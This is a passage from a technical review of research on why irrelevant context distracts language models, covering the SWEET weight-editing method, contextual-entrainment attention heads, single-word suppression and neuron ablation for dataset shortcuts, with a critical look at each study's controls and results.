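In more recent tests, irrelevant sentences affected some open models much more than others. In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 74.5% to 44.0% as the number of distractors rose from 1 to 50, while Qwen3-14B's fell only from 92.5% to 91.0%. Distractors that resembled the problem reduced accuracy more than those that did not, as in GSM-IC.

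Reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, are not always more robust to irrelevant information. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) added irrelevant rules to logic puzzles. Several models made no errors with 128 extra rules, but a 14-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 fell to 65% accuracy with 64.

*QMFOL* (2026) tested whether a longer prompt causes errors regardless of the added text's content. On another set of logic problems, 20 distractors reduced Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 26%. In a control for the extra length, the model scored 75.7%, compared with 76.7% without distractors, so the distractors' content caused nearly all of the decline.

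Evidence on leading commercial models is less direct. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 3% and 8% on average when mathematics problems appeared in altered forms, such as text in unusual layouts. None of these changes added irrelevant sentences, so the result only suggests that such models would also handle those well.

### How SWEET finds what to remove

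Fu and colleagues developed SWEET (Spurious-feature Weight Editing) to find the internal activity behind these errors and remove it permanently. They tested it on five open reasoning models. Four are smaller models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, that DeepSeek trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. The fifth is Alibaba's Qwen3-4B.

To create pairs of problems, the team first used GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, to add an irrelevant condition to each problem in Math500, a set of 500 mathematics questions. For each model, they then sampled 20 pairs in which the model solved the original problem but failed the version with the distractor. They do not describe checking the added conditions by hand, so it may be debatable whether some are irrelevant, as with the donated bread.

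They extract two directions in the residual stream from these pairs. The *token-level* direction comes from comparing the model's activity while it reads the same solution after each of the two prompts. For the kiwi problem, the experimenter would feed the model one of its own solutions twice, first after the original problem and then after the version that mentions small kiwis. At most tokens, the model would make nearly the same prediction both times. But after "On Sunday he picks 88 kiwis", it might predict the total in the first case and "but five" in the second.

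The team uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the two predictions differ at each token. They keep the smallest set of tokens that accounts for half the total divergence. They subtract the residual stream under the original prompt from the stream under the prompt with the distractor at the position just before each of these tokens, then average the differences. They do this for two solutions per pair, one the model wrote for each version of the problem.

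The team computes the *sequence-level* direction from two separately written solutions, one to the problem with the distractor and one to the original. They average the residual stream over each whole solution, then subtract the original's average from the distractor version's. This can capture differences that extend over a whole solution, such as frequent changes of approach.

To combine the pairs, they give more weight to entries of the vector that change consistently:

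*v* = μ / (σ + 0.25*m*)

Here μ is an entry's average difference over the pairs, σ is the standard deviation of that difference, and *m* is the median of σ over all entries. If *m* is 1, an entry with an average difference of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 gets a value of 2/1.25 = 1.6. An entry with the same average but a standard deviation of 7 gets about 0.28. Scaling *v* to length one gives the direction *d* for each layer.

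The directions are fairly stable. Their average cosine similarity with directions from separate sets of pairs was between 0.81 and 0.96, where 1 means two directions are identical. Even though it is stable, the sequence-level direction might represent failing solutions in general, whether or not a distractor caused the failure, because the model solved one version and failed the other in every selected pair. This objection applies less to the token-level direction, which comes from comparing the same text under both prompts.

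The next step is to find which neurons and attention heads write along each direction *d*. Each unit's score is *d* · *c*, averaged over many tokens and solutions, where *c* is the vector the unit adds to the residual stream. A positive score means the unit, on average, pushes the stream towards its state with the distractor. SWEET edits the top 25% of positively scoring neurons along the token-level direction, and all positively scoring heads along the sequence-level direction. Fu and colleagues chose these fractions by testing several on 100 problems excluded from the final evaluation.

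### The weight edit

Instead of setting the selected units to zero, SWEET projects *d* out of their output weights *W*:

*W*′ = (*I* − *dd*ᵀ)*W*

*I* is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. For a single neuron, *W* is a vector and the formula becomes *W* − (*d* · *W*)*d*.

Suppose that *W* = (2, 1) and *d* = (0.6, 0.8). Then *d* · *W* = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, so

*W*′ = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

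Before the edit, at an activation of 3, the neuron added (6, 3) to the stream, which moved it 6 units along *d*. After the edit, it adds (2.4, −1.8) at the same activation, which doesn't move the stream along *d* at all. In both cases, the neuron moves the stream 3 units at right angles to *d*.

This edit is narrower than projecting *d* out of the residual stream, because unedited units can still write along *d*. The edit selects neurons that push along *d* on average, so it also removes their contributions on any tokens where they push the other way.

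### Results

Fu and colleagues tested the edited models on Math500, GSM-Symbolic and three sets of exam and competition problems, each with and without distractors. The table gives each model's average over the five sets.

| Model | With distractors, before | After | Original problems, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen 1.5B | 34.5% | 51.9% | 48.6% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.6% | 73.0% | 76.7% | 74.0% |
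| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen 7B | 56.0% | 65.5% | 65.1% | 68.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 8B | 46.1% | 61.5% | 60.0% | 63.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen 32B | 66.4% | 75.7% | 75.4% | 78.1% |
| Average | 53.7% | 65.5% | 65.2% | 67.2% |

The relative gap, which is the difference between the two accuracies divided by accuracy on the original problems, fell from 17.6% to 2.5%. All five models improved on problems with distractors, by 7 to 17 percentage points.

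Some scores on the original problems fell. The Llama model's accuracy on GSM-Symbolic fell from 73.5% to 71.3%, or 22 fewer right answers out of 1,000. Qwen3-4B had a larger drop, from 54.4% to 40.0%, on AIME, a difficult American competition. That is only 13 problems out of 90, but each problem set counts equally in the average, so this drop accounts for the model's whole decline on original problems. It also helped narrow the gap between Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the original problems and its accuracy with distractors.

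The fraction of heads that SWEET edits may be partly to blame, because Fu and colleagues used the same fraction for every model. In a separate test on 100 problems with distractors, Qwen3-4B solved 88 after SWEET edited the top 5% of the model's positively scoring heads, but only 79 after SWEET edited all of them.

### Over-integration and overthinking

Fu and colleagues conclude that SWEET suppresses two behaviours. They call the first *over-integration*, which means working irrelevant conditions into the solution along with the relevant ones. The second, *overthinking*, means repeatedly questioning, revising or abandoning steps that were already good enough.

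They link over-integration to the token-level direction. Part of the evidence comes from applying the logit lens to the direction, which shows the tokens it favours. Three quarters of the way through the layers, these included "also", "given", "additionally" and "mention". A quarter of the way through, they were mostly unrelated fragments.

At the tokens where the token-level direction was most active, the models' attention heads put 1.6 to 3.5 times as much weight on the distractor as they did at comparable positions elsewhere in the same solution. Attention to the rest of the problem was about the same in both places, so the direction is active where the model is using the distractor.

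Editing along this direction also changed what the models wrote. The share of solutions that repeated wording from the distractor fell from 63.9% to 14.4%. GPT-6-Luna, an OpenAI model, compared 500 pairs of solutions with no labels showing which came from the edited model. It judged the edited solution less distracted in 51.6% of pairs and more distracted in 4.4%. In another 42%, its verdict changed when the two solutions appeared in the opposite order, so the exact percentages are unreliable. Two other judge models, from Anthropic and DeepSeek, also found an improvement, but a smaller one.

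This is good evidence that the edit makes models use the distractor less. It doesn't establish that the direction represents irrelevant conditions specifically, since "also" and "given" could introduce any condition. Two models' top tokens included "unrelated" or its Chinese equivalent, which a model might write when correctly dismissing the distractor. The edit may therefore suppress all discussion of the added condition, including correct statements that it is irrelevant.

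The evidence that the sequence-level direction represents overthinking is weaker. The tokens it promotes make little sense, and Fu and colleagues treat the connection as a hypothesis to test through the models' behaviour. Editing along this direction shortened solutions to the original problems by 4.3%. It also increased correct answers per 1,000 tokens by 10.4% on original problems and 26.6% on problems with distractors, but this measure rises with accuracy even if the model repeats itself just as often. The team also had the judge assess overthinking, but report its verdicts only for over-integration.

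The sequence-level edit raised accuracy on problems with distractors from 53.7% to 61.1%, but the models still repeated the distractor's wording about as often as before (63.5%, down from 63.9%).

### Shorter reasoning gives most of the gain

Fu and colleagues compared SWEET with four methods that shorten a model's reasoning. *Budget forcing* stops the reasoning after 4,096 tokens and prompts the model for a final answer. *DEER* checks the model's confidence in a tentative answer whenever the model writes "Wait", and ends the reasoning if the confidence is high enough. *SEAL* steers the model away from reflection and changes of approach, towards carrying out the next step. *Chain-of-Draft* instructs the model to use no more than five words per step. The table also includes each of SWEET's two edits on its own.

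| Method | With distractors | Original problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 65.2% |
| Chain-of-Draft | 51.0% | 52.2% |
| Budget forcing | 62.4% | 65.3% |
| DEER | 62.6% | 66.4% |
| SEAL | 62.7% | 67.8% |
| Sequence-level edit | 61.1% | 67.9% |
| Token-level edit | 63.5% | 65.3% |
| Full SWEET | 65.5% | 67.2% |

SEAL gains 9.0 points on problems with distractors, about three quarters of SWEET's 11.8-point gain, although its steering vector comes only from solutions to the original problems. Budget forcing does almost as well without changing anything inside the model.

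The token-level edit raises accuracy by almost ten points on problems with distractors and leaves it nearly unchanged on the original problems. Budget forcing has almost the same effects as the edit on both kinds of problem, so this pattern can't show that an edit has removed a particular feature, such as one specific to distractors.

The limit on output length may explain some of these gains. Every model had at most 16,384 tokens for its reasoning and answer, and a solution that reaches the limit may not include a final answer. On problems with distractors, the token-level edit shortened solutions by 20% and reduced the number that reached the limit by about a third. Fu and colleagues report only relative changes, not how many solutions reached the limit before the edit. With a higher limit, the models might have solved some of the problems that they solved only with SWEET, so repeating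 the test with more tokens would help.

The team argues that shortening alone can't explain SWEET's results, because the other four methods all shorten solutions more than SWEET does but are less accurate on problems with distractors. This is reasonable, and SWEET's remaining advantage of 2.8 points over SEAL may well be real. However, the comparison somewhat favours SWEET. The team chose how many units SWEET edits by measuring accuracy on problems with and without distractors, but used fixed settings for the other methods. They also fitted SEAL's steering vector to 100 solutions per model, while its creators used 1,000.

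The three-quarters figure also doesn't show that overthinking causes three quarters of the errors. A model might overthink because it keeps returning to the distractor, in which case stopping it early would fix the same errors as making it ignore the distractor. Applying SWEET and budget forcing together would help test this. If they mostly correct the same errors, the combination should do little better than SWEET alone.

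A shorter reasoning budget won't always help. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), adding a long passage of Shakespeare before each competition problem cut the average reasoning of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b from 24,180 tokens to 11,876 and its accuracy from 73.8% to 64.0%. The irrelevant text may have lowered accuracy by making the model reason too little.

### A broad edit without a matched control

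SWEET changes a large part of each model. In Qwen3-4B, 824 of the 1,152 attention heads score positively, and SWEET edits all of them. If about half of the neurons score positively, it edits roughly one neuron in eight. For the Llama model, that would be about 57,000 neurons, compared with the 500 that Meng and colleagues set to zero. But each edit removes only one dimension from an output with thousands, so the change to any single unit is usually small.

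The effect of the token-level edit seems to depend on many neurons, so the harmful influence apparently doesn't come from a few that someone could inspect and label. On the 100 problems used to choose the settings, the five models averaged 70.4% with distractors when the edit covered the top 0.01% of positively scoring neurons. The average rose to 79.0% when the edit covered the top 5%, and to 82.8% at 25%.

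An edit this broad should be compared with a different edit of the same size, which might also help. Fu and colleagues tried other settings and applied each direction to other types of unit, but neither the paper nor its appendix reports an edit along a random direction or to a matched set of other units. A random direction would be a weak control, for much the same reason as the random neurons in the Bible-verse test. A direction derived from right and wrong solutions to problems without distractors would be more informative. If removing that direction worked as well, SWEET's gains would probably have little to do with irrelevant conditions.

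Another useful test would add a condition that changes the answer. Mirzadeh and colleagues created such problems in a set called GSM-P1. In one, the price of a phone call falls after 10 minutes, and the added condition is that it falls again after 25. Accuracy on these problems should drop if SWEET makes a model attend less to all added conditions, but not if it makes the model better at recognizing irrelevant ones. None of the five sets in the evaluation tests this.

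### Attention heads that plan the calculation

A rival account places the failure in the part of the model that selects which operations to perform. In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes (2026) studied the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They argue that it solves word problems in four stages: it drops the details of the story, plans the operations, fills in the numbers and computes the result.

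The researchers tested the planning stage with pairs of problems in which the second needed one more operation than the first. They gave the model a worked solution that was complete for the first problem but one step short for the second. While the model processed the second problem, they replaced the residual stream at the last token of the solution with the one from the first problem. If the inserted vector contained the plan, the model should treat the solution as finished and give its answer. The patch had 8% of its full effect at layer 30 and 88% at layer 36, which suggests that the plan forms between those layers.

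Qu and Gomes then studied problems with distractors. They wrote their own versions of the GSM-NoOp problems because Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released the originals. They also wrote less distracting control clauses with the same length and numbers. Patching again pointed to the planning stage. They found a small set of attention heads that draw on the distractor. Some of these heads make the wrong plan more likely, and others make it less likely. Strengthening the latter by a single factor corrected 51% of the failures.

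Removing either group of heads made accuracy collapse on problems that the model normally solves. Even the heads that favour the wrong plan therefore seem essential when there is no distractor, which complicates the idea of a spurious feature. If so, the model errs in how it uses a necessary mechanism, and removing that mechanism would be the wrong remedy.

However, strengthening the opposing heads is a form of steering, which can correct an error without revealing its cause. Planning may also be only part of the problem. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that distractors affected both the choice of reasoning steps and the accuracy of the arithmetic. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) found that irrelevant text can change the logits of individual words even when the prompt is a simple factual one with no calculation to plan.

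## Attention heads that repeat words from the context

A language model is more likely to produce a word that has appeared in its prompt, even if the word is irrelevant to the question. *Llama See, Llama Do* named this effect contextual entrainment. It may explain some of the errors that distractors cause in word problems. The effect seems to come from a limited set of attention heads, whereas SWEET edits thousands of neurons.

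Llama 3.1 8B correctly completes "Greece is located on the continent of" with "Europe". If the prompt starts with "Japan is in Asia", the model gives "Asia" a much higher probability. Starting the prompt with only the word "Asia" also raises this probability.

### Four kinds of context

The researchers tested GPT-2 XL and four Llama models on 15 types of fact, such as capital cities and the colours of fruit. They put one piece of context before each question and measured how the logits changed. The table gives averages for Llama 3.1 8B, with example contexts for a question about what colour mangoes are on the inside. The context word is the one that could be mistaken for an answer, such as "white" or "Ottawa".

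| Context | Example | Logit of context word | Logit of right answer | Probability of right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related fact | Bananas are white on the inside | 8.94 → 13.02 | 16.72 → 17.47 | 39% → 47% |
| Irrelevant fact | The capital of Canada is Ottawa | 3.05 → 7.96 | 16.68 → 15.45 | 38% → 35% |
| Random word | Promotion | 3.19 → 7.19 | 16.69 → 15.52 | 38% → 34% |

The fourth kind of context was a false statement, such as "On the inside, bananas are green". False statements raised the logit of the context word more than true ones did, so meaning affects the size of the effect even though random words also produce it.

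A gain of 4 in a word's logit makes the word about 55 times as likely relative to any word whose logit stays the same. Entrainment occurs almost everywhere in these tests, but it usually doesn't change the answer because the right answer starts too far ahead. Even after a random word appears in the context, the right answer's average logit is more than 8 above that word's.

Related facts in the context can even help the model answer correctly. When Llama 3.1 8B continued "In Argentina, people speak the language of", its top choices included "love" and "football". When the sentence "In Russia, the primary language is Russian" came first, they shifted to words such as "Spanish". Across all questions about national languages, adding a related fact raised the probability of the right answer from 23% to 56%. Irrelevant facts had the same effect on these questions, so the added facts may have helped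 only by indicating that the prompt was about facts.

Whether related context counts as harmful depends on the measure. On average, it reduced the logit difference between the right answer and the context word from 7.78 to 4.45, which looks harmful. But the right answer became more probable, because the context also made other continuations, such as "love", less likely.

Repeating words from the context is also useful whenever the prompt contains the answer, such as when a model answers questions about a document. A head that does this is therefore spurious on some questions and necessary on others.

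### The difference from induction heads

Induction heads are attention heads that copy from the prompt. If B followed A earlier in the text and A appears again, an induction head raises the logit of B. For example, if a prompt contains the meaningless string "Category 40 ids node struction" and later repeats "Category 40 ids node", the model predicts "struction" next.

Entrainment doesn't need a repeated cue: the logit of "Promotion" rises even though nothing in the question matches any earlier text. This makes the random-word test the best evidence that entrainment is a separate effect. If the context and the question share some wording, both effects could contribute.

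### Finding the heads with a learned mask

Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads, far too many to test every combination, and testing them one at a time could miss heads that can substitute for each other. The researchers instead trained a mask with an on/off switch for each head. Switching a head off sets its output to zero.

Gradient descent needs quantities that change smoothly, which an on/off switch does not. The method therefore gives each switch an adjustable score, adds random noise, and rounds the result to on or off when the model runs. It calculates the gradient as if there had been no rounding. Training changes only these scores, leaving the model's own weights alone, and minimizes

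loss = (logit of context word − logit of right answer) + λ × (average probability of switching a head off)

The second term penalizes switching off more heads than necessary, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers trained a separate mask for each type of fact and tested it on held-out examples.

The masks switched off between 30 heads (for national languages) and 110 (for the companies behind products), or about 3% to 11% of the model's heads. The mask for capital cities switched off 36, but five repeat runs on the same facts found between 60 and 96. Any two of these runs shared only 32% to 55% of the heads that either had found. Picking heads at random would give an overlap of 3% to 5%, so the search does find heads that matter, but there is no single correct list. Several different sets of heads may do the same job.

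### What zeroing the heads changes

For capital cities, the researchers compared the model's logits with and without a distracting sentence, before and after setting the 36 heads to zero.

| Heads | Context | Right answer | Context word | Difference | Average rank of context word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | None | 19.51 | 8.75 | 10.76 | 1,757 |
| On | Distracting | 20.68 | 12.99 | 7.69 | 38 |
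| Off | None | 19.49 | 7.87 | 11.62 | 1,707 |
| Off | Distracting | 21.21 | 8.01 | 13.20 | 1,290 |

The distracting sentence adds 4.24 to the logit of the context word when the heads are on, but only 0.14 when they are off. Turning the heads off doesn't lower the logit of the right answer, so the intervention is fairly selective. However, the right answer had an average rank of 1.00 in all four conditions, so there were practically no errors to correct. The experiment shows that the heads affect the logits, but on these questions it can't show that they harm accuracy.

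Zeroing the heads also does more than undo the distraction, since the final difference of 13.20 exceeds the model's 10.76 with no context. The training rewards any change that favours the right answer over the context word, so the mask may include heads that have little to do with repetition.

One of the researchers' own examples supports this. After the false statement "The capital city of Germany is Moscow", they asked the model for the capital of Nigeria. The model ranked "Berlin" second and "Moscow" fourth. When they switched off the heads, "Berlin" fell to 53rd and "Moscow" to 68th. "Berlin" was not in the prompt, so these heads can't simply be repeating words. They may also pass on the association between Germany and its real capital.

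Turning off the 36 heads seems to have little effect on other abilities. Average accuracy on ten subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell from 56.3% to 55.5%, although virology lost almost five points. The figures for recalling other types of fact are less reliable. With the heads off, the right answer appears in the model's top three choices exactly as often as in its top ten for all 15 types of fact, so one of the two sets of figures is probably a mistake.

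### Whole sentences

The effect also extends to complete sentences. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) tested 26 models by asking, for example, which country Tokyo is in after the sentence "Paris is part of France." They measured how much the context raised the probability of that sentence as a reply, averaging the change in log-probability over its tokens. The probability rose whether the sentence was true, false or an opinion. For opinions, the average gain was smaller in larger models, falling from 3.91 in the smallest Qwen3 model to 3.35 in one with 32 billion parameters.

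Liu and Chu also checked the models' answers. A true but irrelevant sentence reduced accuracy from 79.4% to 44.7% in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 79.2% to 73.0% in the chat version. False sentences reduced accuracy more, but this result is harder to interpret. The false sentences were about the subject of the question, such as "Tokyo is part of France", so a model might accept the claim instead of merely repeating the words.

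They then trained masks for 16 types of fact and picked out the heads that at least half of the masks switched off. These shared heads made up 2% to 4% of each model's heads. The table averages the results over six models, with a true but irrelevant sentence as the context.

| Heads set to zero | Entrainment | Accuracy with context | Accuracy without context |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.02 | 60.7% | 77.5% |
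| Random heads | 2.01 | 58.8% | 73.4% |
| Heads for that type of fact | 0.05 | 62.1% | 70.7% |
| Shared heads | 1.11 | 64.5% | 75.2% |

When the context was distracting, removing the shared heads corrected more errors than it caused, while removing as many random heads did not. This suggests that the shared heads do net harm in such contexts, which the test on capital cities did not show. But the amount of entrainment removed predicts the benefit poorly. The heads for each type of fact account for nearly all the entrainment, yet removing them gained only 1.4 points with context and lost 6.8 points without it. Some of those heads probably help the model recall the facts.

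### Are the heads shared across types of fact?

The original researchers' results were mixed on whether entrainment heads are specific to each type of fact. They concluded that the heads are specific, because each mask selected a different set. But switching off the heads found for capital cities helped almost as much on questions about largest cities as switching off the heads found for largest cities. It helped much less on questions about company headquarters.

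Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, tested this on 19 types of fact with Llama 3.1 8B. Their prompts had the form "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". They kept only the cases where the model preferred the right answer without the first sentence, and where adding that sentence clearly reduced the preference. They measured how much of the lost logit difference an intervention restored.

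Zeroing 80 heads found from a mixture of all the types restored 146% of the loss on average, slightly more than the 140% for heads found separately for each type. Of the 80 shared heads, 75 also appeared in at least one of the separate searches. Zeroing heads that the separate searches rarely found restored only 8%, and zeroing random heads made the distraction slightly worse. The best explanation is that all the types share a core of heads, while other heads matter more for particular types of fact. Zheng and Shi found a similar pattern in Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B.

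The shared heads were also safer to remove. On ordinary questions without a distractor, the right answer was among the model's top three choices 82.9% of the time before the shared heads were zeroed and 84.1% after. Zeroing the heads found for capital cities instead reduced this to 72.2%, and on questions about constellations it reduced the rate from 85.6% to 41.7%. This casts doubt on the earlier claim that heads found for a single type of fact have little effect on anything else.

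Zeroing the shared heads restored 146% of the loss, which means it pushed the model past its original preference. In a gentler test, Zheng and Shi replaced these heads' outputs at the last token with those from the same question without the distractor. This restored 60% of the loss. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because zeroing affected every token, but they suggest that much of the benefit of zeroing doesn't come from cancelling the distractor. Some of the shared heads may be induction heads, which would also favour "Tokyo" because "The capital of" and "is" occur in both sentences.

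Distraction can also arise because a model makes too little use of the relevant text. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts*, gave a small Llama model 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer. Making 20 selected heads attend more to that document raised accuracy from 59% to 91.6%, while strengthening a similar number of random heads barely helped. This shows that strengthening relevant information can work as well as removing irrelevant information. It doesn't show that weak attention caused the errors, because the experiment steered the model using knowledge of which document was relevant.

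### Suppressing single words

A different approach is to find the words in a prompt that influence the model for no good reason. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, first let a model answer a question as usual. They then delete one word of the prompt at a time and calculate how likely the model would be to write the same response without it:

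influence of a word = | *L*(without the word) − *L*(full prompt) |

Here *L* is the average log-probability per token of the original response, including its reasoning. If *L* is −0.30 with the full prompt and −0.45 without the word "then", the influence of "then" is 0.15. Influence measures only the size of the change, not whether the response became more or less likely, and it doesn't depend on whether the answer was right.

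The same model then goes through the words, starting with the most influential, and judges whether its response depends on each word's value or meaning. Jiang and colleagues call a word *load-bearing* if the model judges that the response depends on it and *inert* if not. The process stops at the first inert word.

For each token, an attention head stores a key, which helps determine how much later tokens attend to it, and a value, which is the information they receive from it. To suppress that word, Jiang and colleagues set its keys and values to zero in every layer, then have the model answer again. Unlike deleting the word, this keeps the other words in their original positions. Suppression is incomplete, though, because the representations of later words in the prompt may already contain information from the suppressed one.

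### Seven ways to choose the word

Jiang and colleagues compared seven ways of choosing what to suppress, including suppressing nothing. They tested Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-4B and Google's Gemma-3-12B on GSM8K and AQuA-RAT, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems.

| Suppressed | Qwen, GSM8K | Qwen, AQuA-RAT | Gemma, GSM8K | Gemma, AQuA-RAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.3% | 69.7% | 86.5% | 65.4% |
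| Most influential word | 44.2% | 60.6% | 67.9% | 60.2% |
| Random candidate word | 73.5% | 68.5% | 84.2% | 65.8% |
| Most influential load-bearing word | 71.7% | 64.3% | 82.0% | 65.0% |
| Most influential inert word | 81.2% | 73.2% | 87.8% | 67.3% |
| Top three inert words | 81.1% | 72.6% | 87.8% | 67.3% |
| Top five inert words | 81.2% | 72.6% | 87.8% | 67.3% |

The conditions differ only in which words are suppressed. If disturbing the prompt or giving the model a second attempt were enough to help, suppressing a random word should have helped too, but it made little difference on average. In all four columns, suppressing inert words raised accuracy and suppressing a load-bearing word lowered it.

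Two further controls chose only among inert words. Suppressing the most influential inert word gained 3.9 points on average, compared with 1.5 for another inert word chosen at random and 0.7 for the least influential. So both the judgement and the influence score seem to matter.

Some of the differences are small. Of AQuA-RAT's 254 questions, Gemma answered five more correctly when inert words were suppressed and one fewer when load-bearing words were. On GSM8K, the method found an inert word to suppress on 92.1% of questions for Qwen but only 15.9% for Gemma, which may be why Gemma gained so much less.

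The very low scores for suppressing the most influential word need another explanation. That word must be either load-bearing or inert, so on each question this method should suppress the same word as one of the other two methods. On GSM8K, Qwen answered 28.3% of questions wrongly without the load-bearing word and 18.8% without the inert one. Suppressing the most influential word should therefore produce at most the sum of these, 47.1%, but it produced 55.8%. Jiang and colleagues elsewhere mention a rule that protects numbers from suppression. If they applied it to every method but this one, the low scores mainly show that a model can't solve a mathematics problem without its numbers.

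The results are also weak evidence about whether models know what influences them. The judge is told that numbers are almost always load-bearing and that common words such as "the" and "and" are almost always filler. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the judge more likely to call function words inert. Using other models as judges worked at least as well for Qwen, whose GSM8K accuracy rose to 82.7% with GPT-5.6 and 83.0% with a small Gemini model.

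Many of the suppressed words came from the instructions on how to answer, not from the problem. They included "sentences", "then" and "final", and for two larger models "concise" and "short". Suppressing a word like "concise" might help simply by letting the model write out more of its reasoning. Applying the method only to words in the problem would show how much of the gain comes from suppressing irrelevant content.

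Even then, the method would identify a word in the input, not a feature inside the model. Setting a word's keys and values to zero stops every attention head from passing information directly from that word to later tokens. Suppressing the word only in the entrainment heads, and comparing the result with suppressing it only in an equal number of other heads, would test whether the entrainment heads carry its influence.

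## Neurons that carry shortcuts from a dataset

Distractors and repeated words are visible in the prompt, so an experimenter can remove them and see how the model answers without them. A shortcut learned from a dataset is harder to spot. The model may have linked certain words with certain answers, or it may have memorized the test question, and the question looks the same either way.

Two teams looked for neurons that carry such shortcuts. Ali and colleagues removed neurons from ordinary models, expecting accuracy to rise. In *Establishing Trustworthy LLM Evaluation via Shortcut Neuron Analysis*, Zhu, Tu and colleagues (2025) altered neurons in models trained on leaked test questions, expecting accuracy to fall.

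### How Integrated Gradients scores a neuron

Ali and colleagues suspected that models keep mechanisms that worked on one dataset and apply them to others, where they mislead. To find the neurons involved, they adapted Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient between a baseline and the actual value. The original method scores each entry *x* of a model's input against a baseline *b*, such as zero:

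score = (*x* − *b*) × (average gradient between *b* and *x*)

The team applied the same idea to a neuron's weight instead of the input:

score = *w* ∫₀¹ [∂*M*(α*w*)/∂*w*] dα

Here *M* is the highest logit in the vocabulary, which belongs to the token the model is about to write. The weight *w* belongs to the neuron's gate, which controls how strongly the neuron fires, and α scales *w* from zero (neuron off) to its full value.

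Suppose the weight *w* is 4, and the gradient is 1 at a quarter of that weight, 0.6 at half, 0.2 at three quarters and 0 at the full weight. The average gradient is 0.45, so the score is 4 × 0.45 = 1.8. Using only the gradient at full weight would give a score of zero.

If the method scaled one neuron at a time in very small steps, the score would equal the change in *M* when the neuron goes from off to on, which is what zero ablation measures. But the team scored all 458,752 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B in 4.7 seconds per question, far too fast to scale them one at a time, so the scores are almost certainly estimates from scaling many neurons together.

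### Choosing what to remove with ten questions

The score doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, so a neuron that pushes the model towards a right answer can score as highly as one that pushes it towards a wrong answer. Removing the highest-scoring neurons would often harm the model, so Ali and colleagues searched for layers where removing them helps.

They averaged the scores over ten questions from a dataset's training set. Then, in one layer at a time, they set the top 5% of neurons to zero, then the top 10%, and so on up to 40%. They kept the combination of layer and percentage that gave the best accuracy on the same ten questions.

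For Llama 2 7B, that makes 256 combinations, each removing between about 550 and 4,400 neurons. Accuracy on ten questions can take only eleven values, so many combinations must have the same accuracy. The paper presents the method as needing no labelled data, but the search does need it, even though the scoring doesn't.

Even so, the search seems to find a good layer. On SST2, a test of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, Llama 2 got two of the ten questions wrong. Removing neurons in layer 10 corrected both. On the full test set, the same change reduced the error rate from 11.1% to 6.5%, the lowest for any layer.

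### Gains on short-answer tests

The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B-chat. In NLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. In BoolQ, it answers yes-or-no questions about a passage, and in Balanced COPA, it picks the more plausible cause or effect of an event.

| Test | Original model | Random neurons removed | High-scoring neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI | 63.1% | 63.2% | 63.8% |
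| MMLU | 44.9% | 44.1% | 49.7% |
| SST2 | 88.6% | 88.7% | 93.5% |
| BoolQ | 70.5% | 70.5% | 78.1% |
| Balanced COPA | 70.8% | 66.0% | 74.4% |

The gains range from 0.7 points on NLI to 7.6 on BoolQ. Training all the model's weights on the full training sets does better, with 88.8% on BoolQ and 90.1% on NLI, but needs thousands of labelled examples.

Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B improved on all six tests, by 0.6 to 10.3 points. Removing random neurons from these models never changed accuracy by more than 0.04 points, which shows that removing just any neurons doesn't help. But the comparison is weak because Ali and colleagues don't state how many random neurons they removed, or whether they also searched for the best layer and percentage when removing them.

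For Llama 3.1 on BoolQ, removing neurons raised accuracy from 75.2% to 85.3% when the ten questions used to find them were all ones the model had answered correctly. Accuracy rose to 82.4% with randomly chosen questions and to 79.8% with questions it had answered incorrectly. On SST2, using incorrectly answered questions lowered accuracy from 88.9% to 87.5%. These results are unexpected because, if the removed neurons cause errors, questions that the model gets wrong should be a good place to find them.

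Ali and colleagues suggest that errors have many causes, while confident right answers reveal shortcuts more clearly. But if the search used the same ten correctly answered questions, the model already had a perfect score on them, so the search could only reject changes that spoiled an answer. In that case it couldn't have found evidence that any neuron was harmful, yet accuracy on the test set rose by ten points.

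The gain also depends little on how many neurons are removed. On BoolQ, removing between 10% and 35% of the layer's neurons gave an accuracy of 80% to 83%. This pattern is easier to explain if the removal broadly changes how the model answers than if a few neurons carry a specific misleading cue.

### A removed shortcut or a better fit to the format

One such change would be a shift in the balance between possible answers. The team's BoolQ prompt calls for a yes or no to "Is the answer to the question encapsulated in the passage?", but the correct answer in the dataset is the answer to the BoolQ question itself. BoolQ's passages are supposed to contain the relevant information, so a model that followed the prompt literally would output "yes" almost every time. Removing neurons that promote "yes" would then raise the score without improving the model's understanding of the passage.

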